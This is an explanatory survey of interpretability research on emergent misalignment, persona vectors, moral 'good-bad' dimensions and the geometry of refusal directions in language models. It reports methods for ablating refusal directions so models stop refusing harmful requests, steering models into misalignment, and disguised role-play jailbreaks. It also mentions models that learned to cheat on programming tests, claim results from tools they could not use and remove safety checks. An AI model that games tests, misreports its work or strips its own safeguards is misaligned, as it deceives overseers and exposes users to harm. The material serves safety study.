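In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a general direction of misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's group took the difference in means between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. Vectors from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). But Soligo and colleagues found more than one direction, since the same method also gave them vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

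Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

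The strongest of the ten, the toxic persona feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. With only 5% bad examples in the training data, the feature was already more active while the model's misalignment score was still zero.

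A persona, in this research, is a character with consistent traits. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many personas during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely, so training on dangerous medical advice strengthens a malicious persona, including its other habits. If this is right, the effect is broad because the pretraining data already linked those habits, and the model only has to shift towards a persona it can already imitate.

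This doesn't mean that all misalignment lies along one direction. Six of the ten features involved sarcasm or something close to it, such as satire, joke advice or scathing reviews. The ten vectors were more similar to one another than random features are, but they weren't equivalent. The researchers chose where to cut off the list, so ten isn't a count of dimensions either.

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 in a project at Anthropic, another AI company. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language and produces a difference in means between two groups of answers. Li and colleagues describe the two groups for the trait "evil" as coming from telling the model to be evil and telling it to be kind. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's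 persona broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment. Developers can use the vectors to monitor such shifts or steer against them.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, checked whether the evil vector tracks behaviour. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a second model judged answers further along the vector to be more evil. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that the vector causes the behaviour.

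Persona vectors are differences in means, so their number depends on how many traits someone describes. A later project mentioned in the textbook extracted ten vectors from the Big Five, psychology's standard five-factor model of personality, one for each end of each trait.

### How far a direction transfers

The directions that agree most closely come from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. In all three data sets, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. Li and colleagues suspected that this shared format explained much of the agreement, so they changed the format and kept the content. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code containing the same false claims. They also used chats in which the assistant merely has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Across the models and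 data sets they tested, training in code format produced about half as much misalignment as training on the same content as advice or chat.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) made a similar comparison with six fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model. The table lists the main similarities from both studies.

| Training data behind the two directions | Cosine similarity | Study |
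|---|---|---|
| Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice; the same content as code | 0.46 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 | Li and colleagues |
| Medical advice; unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| Any two of medical, financial and sports advice | 0.65 to 0.81 | Weckauff and colleagues |
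| Legal advice; security advice | 0.81 | Weckauff and colleagues |
| Medical advice; legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 | Weckauff and colleagues |

Training on data that expressed a liking for bad music produced nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice, while training on the same medical advice written as code produced a noticeably different one. The format of the data seems to affect the direction at least as much as its harmfulness does, so some of the convergence that Soligo and colleagues found may come from the training sets they compared.

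Li and colleagues also tried a direction from one fine-tuned model on another. They used a version of Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that had been trained on bad medical advice. Ablating this model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. They didn't ablate a random direction for comparison, so the increase may not be specific to the insecure-code direction. Still, a direction that reduces misalignment from one kind of training can't be relied on to reduce it after another.

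Models trained on different kinds of advice are also similar in the parts that produce the misalignment direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

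Next, they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing the output of random heads from the same layers gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Using their output from another version restored, on average, 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for bad answers.

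These effects are large, but they come from nine prompts. All three versions started from the same model, so some overlap is likely. None of them was trained on insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no agreement.

Weckauff and colleagues did include insecure code. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful answers from one version's activations, and these classifiers beat chance on each of the other five versions. A modest shared component is enough to beat chance, so this result is compatible with the low similarities in the table.

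### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training, so the model reverts towards the base model's behaviour. Giordani defines an alignment direction as the average activation of an instruction-tuned Qwen model minus that of its base model. Along this direction, the misaligned model was close to the instruction-tuned model in early layers and drifted towards the base model in deeper ones. Giordani also compared how instruction tuning changed activations on insecure code and on toxic text. The strongest component of the change for toxic text closely matched the second strongest for insecure code. If good behaviour in both areas depends on one shared component, training on insecure code would also affect behaviour in ordinary conversation.

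However, the alignment direction contains everything that instruction tuning changes, including tone and format, so drifting back along it doesn't necessarily mean losing values. A result from Wang and colleagues is also hard to explain as a loss of safety training. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had been trained to be helpful but had never had safety training. Beforehand, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong answers, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

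Su and colleagues think the character of the training answers matters more for misalignment than their errors. They fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on answers that were openly malicious or just wrong. Training on the malicious answers produced substantial misalignment and hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test, while training on the wrong answers lowered the scores and produced almost no misalignment. This fits the persona account but conflicts with the strong effect of wrong answers on GPT-4o, even though Su and colleagues took their questions from the OpenAI study. The size of the models may explain the difference.

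Li and colleagues doubt that there is either a general direction or a general persona. They put 822 questions to misaligned models and used the original model's activations to measure how far each question lay from the average training example. Answers tended to be less harmful the further away the question was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. A model with a general evil persona should instead be evil whatever the question. When they instructed four models to be evil, harmfulness barely depended on distance, with an average correlation of −0.08.

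The values behind that average range from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, instructing the model to be evil produced about the same correlation as fine-tuning did, so correlation doesn't always distinguish the two. The distance result is also compatible with a shared direction, because distance could determine how strongly a question moves the model along the direction, while the direction determines what the model then does. The low similarities between advice and code are a more serious problem for the view.

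### What a single dimension predicts

Let s be a model's position along the shared direction, and suppose the rate of each unsafe behaviour b depends only on that position:

rate of b = f_b(s), where f_b never falls as s rises

In the simplest version, every behaviour depends on the direction in the same way, so one intervention should affect many different safety behaviours equally. In a looser version, some behaviours are more sensitive than others, so a small change along the direction might make a model rude, while only a large one would make it recommend violence. Even then, if model A is worse than model B on one behaviour, A can't be better than B on another.

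A model can apparently lose its refusals without becoming malicious, so refusal and emergent misalignment don't behave like one dimension, even in the looser sense. Preliminary tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that ablating the refusal direction doesn't change a model's personality or other behaviour. The helpful-only GPT-4o answered requests that the ordinary model would refuse, but it didn't show broad misalignment. The one-dimension view fits refusal itself better. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering with distinct directions for different refusal categories gives one shared trade-off.

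Some evidence suggests that misalignment changes as a single trait. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false trivia or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers. Across 15 versions, harmful answers, stated intentions and self-ratings rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. But these correlations probably depend heavily on the large difference between normal and misaligned models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misaligned code models averaged 0.39 for harmful answers and 0.36 for self-rated misalignment. The retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful, at 0.43, but their self-ratings averaged only 0.14.

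Weckauff and colleagues found a sharper split between how models behave and how they describe themselves. They asked each of six models 350 questions ten times and counted how many questions received at least one harmful answer. For the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, 87 to 93% of questions did. Asked whether "aligned AI system" or "misaligned AI system" described them better, these models chose "misaligned" in at least 96% of trials. The model trained on bad security advice gave harmful answers to 97% of questions, yet it chose "aligned" every time, as did the models trained on legal advice and insecure code. The same split appeared less clearly in Llama 3.1 70B.

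Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-rated misalignment. That alone is weak evidence of separation, because the two tasks also differ in format. The reversal in behaviour is stronger evidence, at least if a model's description of itself counts as a safety behaviour.

OpenAI's results support the same conclusion without relying on models' descriptions of themselves. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also examined versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. They scored 0% on the main misalignment test but were more likely than comparison models to claim results from tools they couldn't use and to remove safety checks.

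Su and colleagues trained models to show one of three traits (malice, flattery or confident invention) after a trigger. The trigger sharply increased the trained trait and left the other two low. This shows that training can separate the traits, but they may still be linked in a model that hasn't been trained this way.

Misalignment also transfers unevenly between tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a 2026 study of emergent misalignment, compared models that had learned to misbehave in different roles. When acting as tutors, models trained on bad tutoring were considerably more misaligned than models trained on bad critiques, whatever the subject. Changing the task sharply reduced the misalignment, even between similar subjects, and had a larger effect than changing the subject.

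The widest survey of fine-tuned models, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), covers 121 versions of one Qwen model and 92 of one Gemma model. The average score rose in many categories of misalignment, but the variation between versions was larger than the average change. This variation could fit a single dimension, because versions can move different distances along it. But the direction and size of the shifts also varied substantially between categories. Counting the dimensions would require a factor analysis that treats the fine-tuned models as respondents and the categories as questions.

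## The view that models judge everything on one scale of good and bad

If a model placed cruelty, bad advice and false statements on a common scale of good and bad, training that pushed it down the scale on one subject would also push it down on the others. That would explain emergent misalignment, and it would mean that honesty, kindness and fairness partly measure the same thing. The idea has a precedent in psychology, where researchers found that good versus bad is the largest of three dimensions in people's ratings of words.

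### Three dimensions of word meaning

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales with opposite adjectives at each end, such as soft and hard or ugly and beautiful. Ratings on different scales were closely related. For example, people tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales consistently reduced to three dimensions with little loss of information. These dimensions were evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), and they appeared in a wide variety of countries.

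Osgood's three dimensions are compatible with Schwartz's nineteen values because Osgood compared words, while Schwartz compared people. Averaging each word's ratings hides differences between people, such as whether they would choose freedom or security when they can't have both. The national averages on the Inglehart–Welzel map also hide differences between people.

### The same space in language models

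Kozlowski and colleagues compared language models with a modern version of Osgood's survey, in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words. They began with the embedding matrix, the table that holds each token's starting vector. For each of 28 scales, they chose ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings at roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

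A principal component analysis of the positions gave a space much like Osgood's. In all three sizes of Gemma 3, the first component was tied most closely to the bad–good scale, which had the highest loading on it. The second component ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy rather than potency. The third roughly matched activity.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the comparison in the residual stream of two Llama models, using 32 scales. The first component again matched evaluation in the survey. The second and third matched less well individually, but the first three together spanned a similar space in people and models.

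| What the analysis covered | Variation in the first three components | If the scales were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 301 words on 28 scales, Gemma 3 embeddings | 40 to 55% | 11% |
| Positions of 360 words on 32 scales, Llama activations | More than 70% | 9% |
| The 32 directions themselves, 3-billion-parameter Llama | More than 45% | 9% |
| The 32 directions themselves, 70-billion-parameter Llama | More than 33% | 9% |

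The figures for the directions show how a model arranges the scales better than those for the positions, which also depend on the words the researchers chose. In the larger Llama model, the 29 components after the first three hold up to two-thirds of the variation, an average of about 2.3% each, compared with 3.1% each if all the scales were perpendicular. The scales therefore share a large evaluative component, but most of the differences between them lie outside the first three components.

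The size of the first component also depends on which scales are used, because a list with many words of praise and blame will produce a large evaluative component. Psychologists chose the original scales in 1958 to cover as much of the space of meaning as possible, which reduces this problem. The modern survey added 16 more, several about social attributes such as equality and freedom.

The overlap between scales affects models' answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", then asked whether the model associated it more with "soft" or "hard". They applied the steering only where the word itself appeared in the prompt, so it couldn't directly force the answer. Steering on one scale shifted answers on another more when the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions was higher. This spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model,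 but so was the effect on the intended scale, which means the result isn't evidence that the scales overlap less in larger models.

Some of the overlap is probably useful. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that makes directions in the embedding space less correlated, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. People themselves associate kindness with softness, so a model with perpendicular directions for the two would represent human usage less accurately.

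### Good and true on one axis

These studies concern what words bring to mind. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the broader claim that models use one main axis to judge both what is good and what is true. They asked a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to support or oppose statements on 40 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal, and ran a principal component analysis on its activations from just before it answered. In a middle layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation. Its correlation with the model's answers was 0.89, and no other component's correlation reached 0.3.

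Steering along this axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. It shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues then derived a separate axis from true and false statements about alphabetical order. The statements' positions on the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. The correlation was 0.964 for an axis derived from pleasant and unpleasant words.

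Steering against the truth made the model generate arguments for false conclusions. For example, it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically because "i" comes before "h". Stronger steering made such arguments more common in all eight models tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

The two axes could point in quite different directions despite the correlation of 0.995. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, their positions along any two directions that separate the clusters will be highly correlated. Suppose the directions are 60 degrees apart, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the line joining the clusters runs midway between the two directions, and the gap between the clusters is 20 times the spread within each, the two sets of positions have a correlation of 0.99.

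All these tasks also ask for a verdict, and Lu and colleagues measured the activations just before the model gave one. The axis may therefore represent readiness to agree, which would be useful for judging both abortion laws and alphabetical order. It doesn't just represent the next word, because the tasks used different answer words. Lu and colleagues similarly describe the axis as a signal for assent and predict that it will have little influence on a sum such as 3 + 8. They also think it is probably the largest linear part of a more complex structure. In the lender example, an axis like this would correspond to the final score, so finding it wouldn't show how many criteria went into that score.

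### Moral, grammatical and economic value

A good deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch are good in different ways. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish these kinds of good. They wrote sentences describing 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Morality and grammar therefore vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 sentences pairs the same actions with irrelevant objects at four price levels. For example, while donating a kidney, the narrator notices a nurse wearing a $25 Casio in one sentence and a Patek Philippe in another.

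Cho and colleagues had one group of 67 people rate the morality of the first set and another 67 rate its grammar. The average ratings correlated at 0.05, so people judged the grammar almost independently of the deed. Qwen2.5 7B's morality and grammar ratings of the same sentences correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water in villages hit by drought at 9.29.

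Qwen's grammar ratings depended on both grammar and morality, but its moral ratings had almost no correlation with grammar and a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings. Its estimates of economic value were worse, with a correlation of 0.73 with its own moral ratings and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the actual price.

| Rater | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and the rater's own moral ratings |
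|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Eleven models, all open-weight, showed a significant link between morality and grammar. Cho and colleagues report no such effect in closed-weight models, although GPT-3.5's figure of 0.56 looks like an exception. The open-weight Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models didn't show the effect either. Some models therefore separate moral from grammatical good less well than people do, while others do so about as well. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, since it barely correlated with the size of the effect.

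The evidence on price is less clear. Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices but not with people's estimates, and people might also undervalue a watch when they read about it in a story about a theft. OLMo's correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01 when the prompt defined economic value more carefully, so the question may have confused some models. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the link with grammar in all eleven models, and the link with price in 15 of the 19 that had shown it.

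Cho and colleagues also looked for the link inside three models. They took the difference in means between 48 admirable and 48 terrible actions as a moral direction, and built grammar and price directions similarly. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. For the moral and price directions, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle layer. If all kinds of good shared a single scale throughout the model, the correlation wouldn't change sign between layers.

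Next, they changed the models' moral signal during the rating tasks. Removing the component along the moral direction didn't work reliably, so they reversed it by subtracting it twice:

h′ = h − 2(r̂ · h) r̂

In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the direction reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its economic ratings and the true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. The reversal had no such effect on unrelated ratings, such as the sizes of animals.

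If these models had only one scale of good and bad, reversing the moral direction should have made the grammar and price ratings worse. They improved instead, which suggests that the models represent grammar and price separately from morality, and that moral information interferes when they give a rating. Cho and colleagues don't know why ordinary ablation failed, but suggest that models may represent morality redundantly. If so, removing one copy would leave the others in place, while reversing it could partly cancel them.

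Cho and colleagues also tested whether the interference comes from morality or from pleasantness in general, by replacing the actions with morally neutral events, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat. In the eleven models with a link between morality and grammar, pleasantness correlated with the grammar ratings at 0.18 on average, compared with 0.37 for morality. The pleasantness correlation was significant only in Gemma 3 4B. Pleasantness was significantly linked to price in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B it was linked more strongly than morality was. A general scale of good and bad may therefore explain some of the confusion about price, but it explains the confusion about grammar poorly.

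Base models had overlapping directions too, so the overlap doesn't come only from training a model to be an assistant. Cho and colleagues suggest the overlap may come from the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and objects. They suspect emergent misalignment has the same cause.

### One verdict, several standards

A model can use the same mechanisms for every judgment and still distinguish the reasons behind them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. A moral pair might contrast comforting a crying child with mocking the child. Other pairs involve prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators checked which standard applied to each pair.

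In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to moral answers. They then copied each head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how far the answer moved. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other standards. Without it, their share was about 10% smaller for moral pairs. Removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by between a fifth and a quarter, whatever the standard. A single direction also shifted every kind of judgment, even about situations where nobody had done anything right or wrong.

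The models could still tell the standards apart. Given five examples and asked to complete a sentence stating what each phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time. This information only slightly influenced the verdict. When Liga and colleagues removed or swapped the direction for the moral category in eight of the smaller models, moral preferences weakened by 2 to 11% in seven of them. Counting the directions that control the verdict would give a low number and miss most of what these models represent about the standards.

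Representations of morality also have both shared and separate parts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one linear classifier for each of six moral foundations to distinguish sentences about that foundation from neutral ones. In a small OLMo model, the six classifier directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If every pair had a similarity of 0.26, the common component would account for 38% of the total and the participation ratio would be about 4.5 out of 6.

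Even the common component may not be specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could reflect how emotionally charged the moral sentences are. Each classifier also had only 64 training texts, and noise in the estimated directions would make them look more separate than they are.

### Would fewer dimensions make values easier to learn?

Some people hope that values with few dimensions would be easier to teach to an AI. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution shaped human motivation through a few channels. The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions.

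The post applies a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Suppose a person's goals are a weighted sum of k features of the world, such as comfort or safety. A learner can then perform nearly as well as the person after watching m demonstrations, where

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10. These figures agree with the post's estimate of at least 20 billion demonstrations for complex values and about 200 times fewer for simple ones. The post's author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

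Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail, so the formula doesn't show that complex values are impossible to learn. It also assumes that the learner already has the k features and lacks only their weights. If one of the features is "fairness", the formula doesn't account for learning what fairness is.

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant cited emergent misalignment as evidence that values are low-dimensional, since one or a few directions seem to control it. Another raised a related objection, that such a direction shows where the model's current thoughts fall on a scale of goodness but relies on everything the model already knows about goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. A concept can therefore have a low control count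 and a high description count.

The first participant accepted that the concept must be mainly in the weights that the direction acts on, but argued that it can't be enormous. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes and holds a great deal besides ethics. This limits the size of a decent approximation of goodness, but the limit is very high, since 8 gigabytes is enough for about 8,000 long books. Another objection in the discussion was that simple innate rewards don't guarantee simple values, because what people come to value also depends on complicated experience.

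The low-dimensional view is more plausible for a model that has already learned the relevant concepts, as in the persona account of emergent misalignment. But if such a model needs only a few examples, that is weak evidence about how much it had to learn beforehand.

The post also cites principal component studies as evidence that a few dimensions capture most human preferences. One of them, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one. It subtracts a language model's representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, then finds the main directions among the differences. These components include separate ones for helpfulness, safety and humour. This is evidence against a single scale of preference, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions people's preferences have, because the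 components describe differences between a model's representations of the answers.

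## The view that refusal has several dimensions

A chat model may refuse a request because fulfilling it would hurt someone, because the model lacks the necessary abilities, or because the request leaves out necessary information. If one direction controls refusal, either the model has only one reason to refuse, or the direction represents a decision the model can reach for several reasons. Researchers looking for more structure have found extra directions, but these aren't all of the same kind.

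### Concept cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by training a vector instead of averaging activations. They trained it to meet three requirements: adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it stops refusals of harmful ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had fewer side effects. For example, ablating them lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than ablating the difference in means. The difference in means therefore seems to contain some information that isn't needed to control refusal.

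Next, they looked for whole regions of refusal directions. A concept cone consists of all the positive mixtures of a few basis directions:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λᵢ is negative and at least one is above 0

The basis directions bᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to one another. A one-dimensional cone is a single refusal direction, a two-dimensional cone fills a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional cone is shaped like the inside corner of a box. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely.

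Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions worked poorly. Performance declined faster in small models, and in the smallest Gemma 2 model it dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have more room because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the largest Qwen model tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

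A single mechanism could produce a cone. In the lender example, steering alone would find a five-dimensional cone, because any positive mixture of the five ratings raises the single score. Requiring ablation to work as well rules out that cone. But in a language model, ablating one direction in an early layer can weaken another direction in a later layer, so two perpendicular directions could interrupt the same process at different points.

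### A stricter test of independence

Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this by training a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two weren't independent. They therefore proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Directions u and v meet it if, at every layer ℓ,

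cos(h_ℓ, u) = cos(h_ℓ with v ablated, u)

cos(h_ℓ, v) = cos(h_ℓ with u ablated, v)

In other words, ablating one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other, including through any indirect effects in later layers.

They then trained a series of refusal directions to be as independent as possible of the difference in means and of one another. Each direction they report affected refusal more than a random vector did, though later directions had less effect. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and it took four to remove more than ablating the difference in means did. Ablating several differences in means from different layers together brought no such improvement.

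These directions reduced refusal while leaving the model's position along the difference in means almost unchanged. If the difference in means were the model's final decision to refuse, they could have reduced refusal only by changing that position, so the difference in means can't be the whole decision. However, Wollschläger and colleagues measured independence only at the last token of the prompt, and a direction might change the model's position at other tokens. They also note that training every direction on the same example answers may have kept them from finding fully separate mechanisms.

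A search of this kind might also find directions that a model never uses in practice. Wollschläger and colleagues checked for this and found that text alone could change how strongly the activations expressed the first of their independent directions.

### One large direction and several small ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, counted the directions that safety training adds to a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests in disguise, such as those framed as fiction or role-play. They then fitted a linear map from its activations before training to its activations afterwards:

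h_after ≈ W h_before + b

Subtracting the identity matrix from W leaves the change that training made, which they split into perpendicular components from largest to smallest. This method doesn't need a contrast set, so the number of directions it finds doesn't depend on the number of contrasts. However, it misses abilities the model had before training, such as recognising toxic text.

The largest component dominated. In later layers, the model's position along it predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing this component at layer 25 eliminated the refusal ability that training had added. Pan and colleagues also counted how many components it took to account for a fixed share of the change. When they trained the model on example answers, the count was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one in the last layer. When they trained it on preferences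 between pairs of answers, the count was still rising at the last layer.

The researchers interpreted each component by tracing it back to the words that activated it. The largest component in layer 14 responded to harmful subject matter. A smaller one responded to words that set up a hypothetical or fictional scene, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. On a measure of how much each contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25, harmful subject matter scored 0.52, hypothetical wording −0.11 and mentions of ChatGPT 0.09. Removing one of the small components left the model unable to refuse one family of disguised requests without affecting others.

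Suppressing most of the small components together also lowered refusal, even though the dominant one remained. But doing so moved the activations further from those for harmless requests, so the model may have refused less because its activations had become unusual, not because it detected less harm.

Most of the small directions that Pan and colleagues interpreted describe how someone words a request. They suspect that the model learned some of these directions from accidental patterns in the training data. Directions like these add dimensions to refusal, but they aren't values.

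### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases still grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

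Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they are separate, since activations at different tokens differ for many reasons. Steering also didn't distinguish them, because adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

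Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

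Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request. Steering along the refusal direction made the model answer "No" in both cases, even when this meant denying that a bomb could cause harm.

A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on LessWrong, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The team replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by producing whichever words express refusal in the context. If so, it may overlap with the signal for assent that Lu and colleagues described, with the opposite sign.

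A model can also still recognize harm after it has stopped refusing harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept such requests barely affected their internal judgments of harm. In Qwen2, a classifier built on those judgments was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and introduces a training method that couples them to make models safer.

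### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of reasons for refusing, covering eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern safety or acceptable content, and the other four concern requests that a model can't properly fulfil. For each kind, they took the difference in means between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

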